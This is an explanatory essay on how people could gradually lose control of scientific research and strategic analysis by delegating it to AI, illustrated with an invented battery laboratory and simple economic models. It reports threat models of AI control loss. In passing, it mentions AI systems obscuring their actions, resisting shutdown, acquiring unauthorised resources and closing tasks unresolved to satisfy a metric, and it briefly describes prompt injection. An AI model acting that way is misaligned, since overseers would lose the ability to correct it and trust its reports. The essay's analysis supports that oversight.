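# Human disempowerment through gradual delegation of scientific discovery and strategic analysis to AI

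## What would it mean for people to lose control without a takeover?

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence as people hand over work and judgment to artificial intelligence (AI) in many small steps, without any AI system seizing power. Most writing on extreme risks from AI instead concerns a takeover, in which AI systems seize control against human wishes, usually quickly. Gradual disempowerment can happen through delegation alone. People give an AI system a task and some of the choices about how to do it, then do the same with larger tasks, until the choices they have kept have little effect on outcomes.

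Scientific research and strategic analysis matter especially here because research shapes what a society knows how to do, and strategic analysis shapes what its leaders believe they can choose. Strategic analysis means forecasting, finding options, estimating their effects and recommending one to a decision-maker.

Suppose the AI systems at a battery laboratory propose spending two years on one family of solid electrolytes. They have read the literature, designed a first round of experiments, run it on the laboratory's robots, analysed the measurements, scored the results against criteria they also drafted, and written a six-page case for going ahead. The laboratory's director reads it, asks the system that wrote it a few questions, finds the answers sensible and approves the proposal.

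A person who approves a research programme proposed by AI systems keeps some control. She picked the field, holds the budget and can reject the proposal. But she has not seen the other compounds that the systems considered and dropped, and she does not know which failed runs they left out of the analysis, or why. If she rejected the proposal, she would want another, and the same systems would write it. Nothing here is sinister, and the programme may be excellent, but the systems had settled most of the decision before the document reached her. When assessing such an approval, it is useful to ask who could in practice have decided otherwise.

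### The stages of research and of strategy

Research can be split into roughly five stages, each with a counterpart in the analysis behind a strategic decision. In the table, a ministry is deciding how to respond to a foreign supplier that has restricted exports of a mineral.

| Stage | In the laboratory | In the ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Which property of which materials to pursue | Whether this is a trade dispute, a security problem or neither |
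| Designing a method | Which experiments would tell the candidates apart | Which options to compare, using which models and evidence |
| Doing the work | Running the experiments and collecting data | Forecasting, and estimating what each option would do |
| Judging the result | Whether the effect is real and big enough to matter | Whether to trust the estimates, and which option looks best |
| Deciding what to do with it | Publishing, scaling up, continuing or stopping | Recommending an option and acting on it |

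People can delegate any of these without the others. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI systems that run physical experiments, describes two such cases. In one, a robot dispenses liquids from a script while a person selects every experiment. In the other, an optimisation program selects every experiment and a person carries them out. The review therefore assesses the whole arrangement, including the people, so that a label on the equipment does not hide who is responsible for the objectives, for ambiguous results and for confirming a claim. It also warns that a system can increase its throughput without its record supporting its claims any better. This matters to the director because six pages can report many completed experiments without giving her much reason to believe the conclusion.

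Several recent scales describe how much of the research process people have delegated to AI. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) has six levels, from 0 to 5. At level 1, a system performs one bounded task, such as analysing a dataset. At level 3, it selects and runs experiments to answer a question that people have fixed. At level 4, which roughly matches the director's laboratory, it forms subsidiary questions and hypotheses, does the experiments and communicates conclusions within a broad domain that people have defined. At level 5, it also identifies the important problems. The levels measure how much people intervene, so a high level does not guarantee good science.

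For the fourth stage, judging the result, *AutoResearch AI* (2026) tracks who has the authority to validate a finding separately from who does the work. At its level 2, AI carries out substantial parts of the research while people remain responsible for verification, acceptance and accountability. In May 2026, the paper described this kind of work, along with simpler assistance, as the dominant practice and treated its higher levels mostly as targets. However, it is hard to keep all of the judging with people. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on an open AI model for mathematics and search, includes a five-level scale for experimentation. At the middle level, the AI designs routine experiments, adapts the plan and refers "consequential interpretations" to humans. Either a person or the AI must first recognise which interpretations are consequential, and if the AI does so, it is already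 doing part of the judging.

Nor does the choice of question come last in practice. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (2025) describes The AI Scientist, an early system for automating machine-learning research, as choosing its own topics as well as writing the code and drafting the papers. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (2025) presents a system called SAGA, whose agents propose new research objectives as results come in, and which people can run in three modes:

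- In co-pilot mode, scientists accept or revise each proposed objective and each analysis.
- In semi-pilot mode, they review progress reports and give feedback that guides the next objective.
- In autopilot mode, they do not intervene.

Even in the first mode, the AI makes the initial suggestion. The second mode is close to the director's position. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) describes the human role at full autonomy as that of a "high-level strategist and validator", but a person who sees only a summary cannot validate the work behind it.

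The ministry can come to delegate more in the same way. An official might first have an AI system run a forecast that the official specified, then ask it for a list of options, then let it score them, and finally rely on it to identify which problems deserve the minister's time. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the main paper on the subject, describes a possible future in which politicians ostensibly make the decisions but look to AI systems for advice on what legislation to pass, how to write it and even what the law is. The minister can reject any option on the list but will find it much harder to notice that one is missing.

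### What counts as control

Control here means the ability to understand, refuse, redirect and take back a research programme. The director understands the programme if she can explain why the laboratory chose it and what result would count against it. She can refuse it if at least some people in her position would accept the consequences of saying no. She can redirect it if the work actually changes when she changes its aim or method. She can take it back if she, or other people she could realistically find, could continue it without the AI systems. Each ability is a matter of degree, and an institution could lose one well before the others.

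A broader definition comes from Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They complain, fairly, that writers on loss of control seldom explain what control is, and they propose that it is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On their account this takes four things:

- the ability to set goals and to change them later
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening
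- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way
- parts whose own goals fit the larger one

This covers most of the fourfold test. Understanding belongs with sensing, refusing and redirecting belong with changing goals and intervening, and taking back depends on capacity.

The two definitions can give different answers. If the director asked for better batteries and reliably gets them from systems she cannot follow, then on a simple reading of "setting and getting goals" she has lost nothing. That seems right for much technology, since few people could repair the lift they ride in and this does not trouble them. It is less convincing for research, because research changes what people want to pursue. A surprising result may show that the original goal was poor, and someone who cannot follow the result is badly placed to revise the goal. The requirement that people be able to re-set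 their goals already suggests that they need some of this understanding.

Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. Directors of large laboratories have always signed off on work they could not have done themselves. The laboratory ordinarily kept control even where its director did not, because some postdoctoral researcher there understood the work, could have argued against it and could have done it another way. The worrying case is one in which nobody in the laboratory could do so either. A person may also keep control at one level, such as the annual budget, and lose it at another, such as the choice of method.

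They also conclude that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. In one of their examples, fake AI-written submissions swamp a research journal. The editors can no longer do what they set out to do, even though no machine is running the journal.

### Neighbouring dangers

In a takeover, an AI system works against the people who are supposed to direct it. Writers usually trace this to a failure of alignment, which is how far an AI system does what the people it serves want. (Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word to institutions, so an economy or a state can be more or less aligned with its people.) When control is lost through gradual delegation, the director's systems may be doing exactly what she asked. But gradual delegation can also help create the conditions for a takeover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI,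 gives three conditions for AI systems to escape control: they must have the capabilities, they must tend to use them harmfully, and people must deploy them where they have access and opportunity. A laboratory that has handed over both its experiments and their evaluation has gone some way towards meeting the third condition.

Misuse requires someone who means harm, and nobody in the story of the director does. When such a person is present, misuse and loss of control can easily combine. An attacker can hide instructions in a document or web page that an AI agent will read, a technique known as prompt injection, and staff who cannot follow the reasoning behind a programme will struggle to notice that someone has manipulated it.

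Unemployment is different from losing control. The director keeps her job and salary even as she loses control, and many people could lose their jobs in a world that other people still firmly direct. The two are linked through junior posts, because a laboratory that stopped hiring beginners would save money for some years but eventually have nobody who could take the work back from AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes mixed evidence on employment so far. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect of AI on overall employment, while other research found falling employment among younger workers in American jobs exposed to AI.

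AI could also let a few people gain power over everyone else, in which case humans still decide, but fewer of them. From inside the laboratory, this may be hard to distinguish from a general loss of human control. If staff at the company that supplies the AI systems chose the criteria for a promising result, the director's lost discretion has gone to identifiable people. But if they, too, just approve summaries, it has not really gone to anyone.

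Chin's earlier paper, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), lists sudden and gradual loss of control as two of six catastrophic risks. Leading AI companies typically base their capability tests on sudden loss of control, weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, but not on gradual loss of control. It is not obvious what a capability test for gradual loss of control would look like, since so much depends on what the people around the system can still do.

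### Active and passive loss of control

The first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) gave the best-known version of the distinction between active and passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for instance by obscuring what they are doing or making themselves difficult to shut down. They may do this because someone designed or instructed them to, or it may be unintentional. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems and oversight fails for one of two reasons. The decisions may be too opaque, complex or fast for people to oversee them meaningfully or have much incentive to try. Or people may trust the systems strongly, face no requirement to check them, and stop checking. "Passive" describes the AI systems' role, even when people actively choose to delegate. The director's case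 is passive and has elements of both kinds of oversight failure.

After drawing the distinction, the 2025 report spent the rest of the section on active loss of control, the kind researchers discussed most. It listed among the evidence gaps that passive loss had received particularly little study. The 2026 report's section on loss of control covers only active scenarios. A footnote on passive scenarios refers readers to the section on human autonomy for a partial discussion of similar ones.

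That section deals mainly with individuals: whether relying on AI weakens their critical thinking, whether they accept its suggestions too readily, and whether some grow emotionally dependent on chatbots. Some of this is directly relevant to whether the director can still judge a summary. But a laboratory could lose control of its research even if everyone in it still thought critically, because they could no longer keep up with the work. Classifying passive loss of control under personal autonomy leaves no proper place to discuss who makes decisions inside an institution.

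Other recent work mostly has the same focus. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) restates the distinction but covers only active, unintentional loss. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) define the danger as an AI system diverging so far from its authorised constraints that its operator cannot prevent, contain or reverse the results. They expect this to emerge gradually, yet all seven of their warning signs, including deception and unauthorised acquisition of resources, concern what the AI system does, and all seven could be absent in the director's laboratory.

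*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses a broader definition, which explicitly counts "passively ceding control" as loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes emerging research on systemic risks of this kind, and adds that people could also cause a loss of control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems.

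### Where the idea came from

The worry about slow, undramatic loss predates the present generation of AI. Kulveit and colleagues trace it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 sorted existential risks, meaning those that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. In a whimper, civilisation continues to advance but drifts irrevocably towards a state where almost nothing people value remains. Bostrom's main example was evolutionary development that erodes human potential or even core human values. He thought this might take a very long time but still matter for present policy, because early choices could lock in the path. He classed a badly programmed superintelligence as a bang rather than a whimper.

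In 2019 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure, which crowds out what they cannot measure. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's 2023 classification of AI risks includes a gradual handover of control driven by competition between institutions. In 2024 Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasted "decisive" AI catastrophes with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms build up and weaken society until some event triggers its collapse.

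Kulveit and colleagues combined these strands in 2025 into an argument that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on human work and thought, and may stop doing so once AI supplies both. They say similar arguments could be made for research or law, but don't develop them because they consider their three systems enough to establish the danger. They mention research only twice more, when they call for ways to measure human influence over it and when they suggest requiring AI outputs to be understandable so that people can still navigate science. They do not work out how the argument would apply to a laboratory or a scientific field, where the work that people hand over is also how they find out what is going on.

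## Why would people keep handing over more of the work?

Kulveit and colleagues rest their argument on six claims about economies, cultures and states:

1. Large social systems currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems in line in two ways. They act on them explicitly, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. They also influence them implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
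3. If AI supplies the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can spread. Money can buy political influence, for instance, which can bring in more money.
6. If the systems drift far enough, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, which would be an existential catastrophe.

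Much of the argument depends on implicit influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call implicit alignment. They think people underrate it because nobody has seen a society without it. This part of the argument also applies most easily to research.

### What institutions have needed from scientists

Research is explicitly aligned with human interests in many ways. Legislatures vote on science budgets, grant panels turn down proposals, and ethics committees stop trials. Research is also implicitly aligned because institutions have had to find people who can do research and analysis and keep them willing. Those people can object, refuse, leak or leave. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, held up approval of the sedative thalidomide in the early 1960s because she found the safety evidence inadequate. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the atomic bomb project in 1944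 once he believed that Germany was not going to build a bomb. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who had worked on a secret history of the Vietnam War, gave it to the press in 1971.

Implicit alignment is a limited check. The bomb project carried on without Rotblat, and plenty of scientists have worked willingly on terrible things. It probably matters most when many of the people an institution needs would object at once, or when its leaders expect that they would and so never propose the plan. Both depend on how many people are involved. Any one of forty analysts preparing an assessment might leak it, but if two people and an AI system prepare it, far fewer people know enough to object.

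AI companies still depend on their staff in this way. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over safety and has since been invited to speak to current employees. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive also signed, so this was not simply a case of staff opposing management. But such a request carries weight partly because the companies still need most of the people who signed it. If the companies automate AI research, employees who sign a later request will have less leverage because the companies will depend less on their work.

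The claim about bad rewards also fits research rather well, since universities and funders already reward long publication lists and striking results. Scientists who are embarrassed to publish weak findings limit this a little, but a system instructed to maximise accepted papers has no such restraint unless someone builds it in. The problem would also spread beyond research, since a government might come to rely on AI analysis when deciding how to regulate the companies that supply it.

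Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute economic disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, though they may be richer than before. In absolute disempowerment, they lose the means to look after themselves. Suppose people direct all 100 projects in a scientific field today and 200 out of 10,000 in ten years. They direct twice as many projects, but their share has fallen from 100% to 2%, which is a relative loss. The loss becomes absolute if they can no longer run even the original 100, perhaps because AI-run projects have bid up the price of instrument time.

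A relative loss could lead to an absolute one if it removes powerful institutions' reasons for looking after people. The conference version of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, gives the example of a state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits and so has little incentive to give citizens a voice. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such states to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which live largely on oil. It also says that most people in those countries live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Those two are better examples of relative disempowerment, because the state provides for its citizens fairly well but gives them little say.

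Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, sensibly argue that delegation alone does not show that disempowerment would be permanent, because people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Anyone who claims it would be permanent has to explain how people would lose these too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also objects that gradual scenarios take uninterrupted technological progress for granted.

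### Four pressures to delegate

Kulveit and colleagues identify four pressures that would lead employers to replace people with AI. All four apply to the battery laboratory.

The first reason people would hand over more work is competition. If one laboratory uses AI to screen compounds and publishes in March instead of September, a competing laboratory may lose credit for the discovery and then its next grant, so it buys the same tools. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with autonomous agents. So the first handover looks like buying better equipment, and each later one reduces the human part of the team a little more. This assumes that funders and customers reward speed. If funders paid extra for work that the applicants could explain, competition would favour the laboratories whose staff still understood it.

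AI labour is cheap to copy. Training one electrochemist takes about ten years, whereas a laboratory with a good AI system can start ten more copies in an afternoon if it can pay for the computing power. People's share of the work can therefore collapse even if nobody is dismissed. The copies are likely to share the same blind spots, though, so agreement among a hundred of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred scientists. More copies also can't always make up for missing ability. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that no number of first-year computer-science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Similarly, a laboratory cannot replace its best scientist with any number of copies of a system that cannot do what she does.

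The third pressure, falling investment in human skill, can begin before the AI systems are good enough to justify it. If enough students considering a six-year doctorate guess that AI will be doing the job by the time they finish, they will train for something else, and laboratories will then need AI because there is nobody to hire. Universities might cut expensive practical courses for the same reason. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that if people offload research tasks wholesale, the world will eventually stop producing human experts, because much of their expertise comes from doing the work and never gets written down. The paper recommends that students keep running experiments even where a model has already predicted the outcome accurately. This is good advice, but following it costs money, and a laboratory that pays for the training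 may lose the trainee to one that did not.

Finally, some rules make employing people harder than using AI. The director pays payroll tax on a researcher's salary, observes limits on working hours, sponsors visas and grants parental leave. She does none of this for an AI system. These rules exist for good reasons, but they also give her a reason to use AI instead. Some rules work in the other direction. A clinical trial, for example, needs a human investigator who is responsible for it. This protects the investigator's job, but it does not ensure that the investigator has much left to decide.

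### The production web

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) tell a fictional story in which such pressures lead to an economy that no longer needs people. Technology companies sell "management assistant" software, which learns its objectives by imitating human business leaders. Managers use it to automate most of their own jobs. Firms that insist on keeping human workers cannot match their rivals' prices, and almost all of them close or automate. This goes well for some years, as goods get cheaper and most people who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay.

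Then the automated firms begin to deal mainly with one another. Companies in materials, real estate, construction, utilities, freight and precision manufacturing form a "production web" that can keep running without outside inputs. Auditors find no paper trail they can follow, and board members cannot tell whether the firms are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time people agree that the web is harming them, they already rely on it for their basic needs.

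Critch and Russell identify two competitive pressures: firms automate to operate faster, and they prefer automated partners to close deals faster. A firm that keeps a person in its purchasing department is both slower itself and an inconvenient customer for other firms, so it can lose business even if its product is better. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) retells this story and adds competition between countries. In its version, several governments require human oversight of major business decisions, and others immediately offer tax incentives to attract the firms.

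Competition could push scientists to hand over more decisions to AI. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose markets in which AI agents and human scientists would negotiate over funding, laboratory time and data. They expect hypotheses to take almost no effort to generate, and the means of testing them to become scarce. Scientists now coordinate partly through trust and informal conversation, but the researchers doubt that this is fast enough for AI agents, which may instead need automated contracts and reputations that other agents can verify. They want human researchers to take part and the rules to keep track of accountability. But in a market that fast, a laboratory whose director had to approve every exchange would be inconvenient to trade with.

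The production web is a hypothetical scenario that requires several things to go wrong together. Critch and Russell also mention a real incident, the "flash crash" of 2010, which turned out much better. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped over $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes, but people were able to step in afterwards and reverse the damage. Most research also differs from the production web because it depends on outside funding. AI research comes closest to a closed loop, since the AI systems it produces can do the next round of research.

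### Why the last human steps become the most tempting to remove

Suppose a project takes people 100 weeks. They hand 90 weeks' worth of the work to AI systems, which do it 50 times faster, and keep 10 weeks' worth for themselves: choosing the question, checking the analysis and deciding what to do next. The AI part now takes 1.8 weeks and the human part still takes 10, so the project takes 11.8 weeks and runs about 8.5 times faster than before. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, a formula from computing. If people do a share *h* of the work and AI speeds up the rest *s* times, the whole project speeds up by

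1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

The laboratory could now try to go faster by buying faster AI or by handing over more of the human work.

| | Length of project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| People do 10%, AI does the rest 50 times faster | 11.8 weeks | 8.5 |
| The same, with AI twice as fast | 10.9 weeks | 9.2 |
| The same, with AI that takes no time at all | 10 weeks | 10 |
| People do 5%, AI does the rest 50 times faster | 6.9 weeks | 14.5 |

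If AI does 90 weeks of a laboratory's 100-week project 50 times faster, the project takes 11.8 weeks, and the 10 weeks of work still done by people make up about 85% of that time. Handing half of that remaining work to the AI would save another 4.9 weeks. The same saving would have shortened the original project by only about 5%, but it would shorten the automated one by 42%. Making the AI infinitely fast at the work it already does would save only 1.8 weeks.

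Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company began handing over more of its own work. As its AI model Claude began writing most of the company's code, human code review became a new bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now also reads proposed changes before they are merged.

The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which applies it to hardware design, warns that real workflows are not serial. If a scientist can check the first batch of results while the second is running, her check delays the work much less. For routine work, *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) describes another option, in which a laboratory could run more projects, each at its present speed. That relieves the pressure on any single project but gives the same scientist more to check.

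Physical experiments matter even more, because they reduce the benefit of removing people. Suppose 40 of the original 100 weeks were spent charging and discharging test batteries, which AI cannot speed up. The project would take 51 weeks after automation, and halving the remaining human work would shorten it only to about 46. The temptation to remove people should therefore be weakest where physical processes limit the pace, as in drug trials, and strongest where nearly all the work happens on computers, as in mathematics, much AI research and most strategic analysis.

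In AI research, the temptation to delegate more may be larger than Amdahl's law implies. Tadepalli models the research as a set of interdependent tasks, so the tasks that only people can do limit output, however much computing power a company has. Under Tadepalli's assumption about how far one task can substitute for another, halving the human-only share of tasks raises that limit about sixfold, partly because researchers can concentrate on the tasks that remain. The company would still need enough computing power to get near the new limit.

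Workers can benefit from being the bottleneck. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model work whose quality depends on every task going well. When machines take over some tasks, workers can concentrate on the rest, and their income can rise. But in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans adds that once full automation becomes credible, a worker's contribution may become more valuable even as her employer's alternatives to her improve. A scientist who checks the analysis might therefore be best paid shortly before the laboratory replaces her. Gans and Goldfarb also find that employers may need to automate several tasks together, even when the machines improve smoothly. A laboratory might keep people on three steps for years and then automate all three at once.

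Removing the last human steps may still be unwise, because Amdahl's law covers only how long a check takes, not what the check is for. A five-week check is worth the time if it would catch a mistake that would otherwise waste the next two years.

### Two laboratories

A laboratory might cut its review even if it knows that doing so lets errors through. Suppose two laboratories compete for contracts worth 10 units. If they work at the same speed, they get 5 each. If only one cuts its review, it finishes sooner and wins 8, leaving 2 for the other. But the errors from each laboratory that cuts its review do 2 units of damage to that laboratory and 2 to its rival, which may, for instance, build on the faulty results.

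| | B keeps review | B cuts review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| **A cuts review** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each is better off by 1 if it cuts its review, whatever the other does. So both cut, and each gets 1 instead of the 5 it would have got if neither had.

The numbers are invented, and the result assumes that the laboratories choose once, at the same time, cannot make a binding agreement, and care only about their own payoffs. It also assumes that review is slow but catches real errors, and that those errors do not hurt the careless laboratory too badly. If they reduced its payoff by more than 3 units instead of 2, neither laboratory would cut review. The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026) warns of this kind of loss, saying that a disaster could bring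 a furious public backlash and excessive regulation. But a backlash would also hurt the careful laboratory, so it gives each laboratory less reason to be careful than the total harm would suggest.

Liability can change the outcome. If a court makes each laboratory compensate its rival for the damage, a laboratory that is the only one to cut review gets 4 instead of 6, and keeping review becomes the better choice whatever the other does. Any expected penalty above 1 is enough, but if courts trace the damage to the missing review only one time in four, the actual penalty has to exceed 4. Mills reports that some people who are optimistic about AI safety point to civil or criminal liability. She also cites a forecast that more than $7 trillion will be spent on AI over five years, which the companies will need to earn back.

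Reputation would work if funders or customers paid a premium of more than 1 for properly reviewed work. To do that, they would have to recognise such work, and the director's six-page summary might read the same whether or not the work had been properly reviewed.

Repeated interaction can also help sustain review. Suppose the laboratories meet repeatedly, and each will keep its review for as long as the other does. A laboratory that cuts review gains 1 in that round and loses 4 in every later round. It is better off keeping review if it values each round at least a fifth as much as the one before, which is not a demanding condition. The condition is harder to meet if the rival takes many rounds to notice the cut, and it fails if a single round settles the contest.

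The leading AI companies often talk as if they would be careful only if their rivals were too. Anthropic once committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. It dropped the pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company has since said it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Pausing development is a bigger step than keeping a review of AI's work, but the preference is the same. A company that simply wanted to carry on could give the same explanation, so Anthropic's is weak evidence by itself. *Pacing the Frontier* is stronger evidence,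 because it has signatories from several rival companies and also described "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone.

Anthropic argues that a pause in AI development would be difficult to verify because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Human review of AI work is even harder to observe from outside. An inspector could confirm that a data centre was switched off, but would have to question the staff to find out whether anyone had understood an analysis before approving it.

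## If people still set the goals, do they still decide?

Suppose the battery laboratory has handed over almost everything to AI, and its director chooses only the goals. She may still be in charge. The owner of a shipping company doesn't need to know how to dock a ship, and a health minister can set vaccination policy without being able to build an epidemiological model. A patient with early prostate cancer may have to choose between surgery, radiotherapy and monitoring. His doctors know far more about these options than he does, but only he knows how much he would mind each side effect.

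### Directing experts

In *Democracy, Participation, and Information* (2019), the philosopher Thomas Christiano defends this kind of control for whole societies. In his view, citizens can rule by choosing their society's aims and the trade-offs between them, while the rest of the state works out how to achieve those aims. Citizens don't need to follow the reasoning behind each policy. Surveys find that 30% to 60% of people get basic political questions wrong, but people know just as little about what is in their food or how tax law works. They get by because they can rely on others who do know.

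The vote has also benefited people with little expertise. Thomas Christiano cites the economic historian Gavin Wright on the American South, where Black people and poor white people lost a great deal of public money for schools after states stopped Black people from voting. They regained much of it fairly soon after the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

American law takes a similar view of control. When one person acts for another, it calls the first the agent and the second the principal. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) quotes the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of the law, which presupposes that a principal can assess the agent's performance, give instructions and end the relationship, but not that she can do the agent's job.

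However, Thomas Christiano thinks that besides choosing the aims, citizens need reasonable confidence that their society is pursuing them, partly so that they can reconsider those aims once they see the results. A parent in Alabama could see whether the county had built a school, but the director will find it much harder to tell whether two years of work on electrolytes served her purpose.

In a democracy, this confidence can come from overlapping understanding, which Ivanković (2015) describes in *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture*. An economist explains a policy to an analyst, who explains it to politicians and journalists, who explain it to everyone else. Nobody understands the whole policy, but each person knows enough to question the one before. If a single AI system does the economics, drafts the analyst's brief and answers the journalist's questions, the same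 explanations still reach the public without anyone along the way having tested them.

### How the role can become empty

Suppose the director tells her AI systems to find a safer battery that is cheap to make, and they return three possible programmes after dropping several hundred others. Human advisers drop options too, and *Choice via AI* (2026), which models an adviser who may overlook some of the available choices, notes that its results apply to any adviser. A shorter list can even be an improvement. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) describes a system with an adjustable setting, which ranges from letting people take any action to letting them take only the one the AI ranks highest, leaving them no agency. The director has no such setting. Ivanković also points out that people often choose differently when the same options are described differently,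 so whoever writes the descriptions has some influence over the choice even when the list is complete.

The systems also have to interpret the goal. A safer battery might be one that seldom catches fire, one that burns slowly when it does, or one that is less toxic to the people who make it. The director could write more careful instructions, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare this to writing a contract, which can never cover every situation. The same is true in agency law, where an agent must still decide what to do when the time comes, however detailed the instructions. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that authority often begins at this stage, before anyone makes a final decision, as when an AI system turns a person's need into a predicted cost. If the director's systems define safety as the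 temperature at which a cell ignites, they have already decided how much the factory workers' health will count.

The director then relies on the systems to assess whether they have succeeded. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to resolve customer complaints quickly and may close them unresolved. A manager who looks only at the number closed will be pleased. The director's new battery passes the fire test that the systems selected, and their report describes the safety problem as largely solved and suggests working on storage capacity next. She has set every goal the laboratory has had, but she agrees to this one because nothing she has read gives her a reason not to.

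A person can recover from any one of these problems fairly easily. The director could learn that the systems had written a poor menu if independent engineers tested the batteries, or that the systems' tests had missed a fault if customers reported fires. But when the same systems do all of it, she no longer has a separate source of information that could show her the mistake.

### Formal and real authority

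*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors. But the board may defer to the top executives, who often approve whatever the divisions propose. The board and the executives could refuse, but they seldom do if the people below them know more and want roughly the same things.

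In their model, a principal and an agent face several possible projects, which look identical until someone investigates. Some are bad enough that nobody would pick one blindly. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and a higher *E* costs her more time and effort. The agent learns the same with probability *e*. There are then three possible outcomes:

- If the principal has learned the answer, she picks the project that is best for her, which is worth *B*.
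- If only the agent has learned it, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it. On average, this is worth α*B* to her, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how well his preferences match hers.
- If neither has learned it, they do nothing and she gets nothing.

The principal's expected payoff is therefore

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − the cost of learning.

The agent has real authority when he knows the answer and the principal does not, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. She always keeps the formal right to refuse, but she approves his project because it is better than nothing and she has no way to find a better one.

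The following adaptation to the director and her AI systems is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. The best project is worth 100, and the effort of learning reduces the director's payoff by 50*E*². Aghion and Tirole let the agent decide how hard to work, but here *e* is fixed, on the assumption that it depends on the AI's capability. A small increase in *E* adds 100(1 − *e*α) per unit to the director's payoff, because investigating gains her only the difference between the best project and what she would have got by trusting the AI. The extra effort subtracts 100*E* per unit. Her payoff is highest where the two amounts are equal, at *E* = 1 − *e*α.

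| | Weaker AI | Stronger AI | Stronger AI, after α falls unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the AI learns the answer (*e*) | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Match with the director's preferences (α) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Chance that the director learns it (*E*) | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| AI has real authority | 7% | 72% | 72% |
| No project goes ahead | 17% | 4% | 4% |
| Director's net payoff | 52.9 | 78.9 | 50.0 |

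When the laboratory gets the stronger AI, the director investigates less, and her own chance of learning the answer falls from 76% to 24%. Investigating has become a poor use of her time because the AI will probably find a good project anyway. The AI's real authority rises from 7% to 72%, and the director's net payoff rises by about half.

This could look like success. The laboratory gets better results, fewer decisions end without a project being chosen, and the director has more free time. She also overrules the AI as often as before. Assume that only two projects are worth considering and that the wrong one is worth nothing to her. Then α is the probability that she and the AI favour the same project. She overrules the AI when they both know the answer and disagree. This happens in 4.6% of decisions with either system, because she checks less often but the AI has a proposal more often.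 Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often bosses overrule their subordinates as one way to measure real authority, but they warn that subordinates may not propose what they expect the boss to reject. In this example, the count would not reveal the change even if the AI held nothing back.

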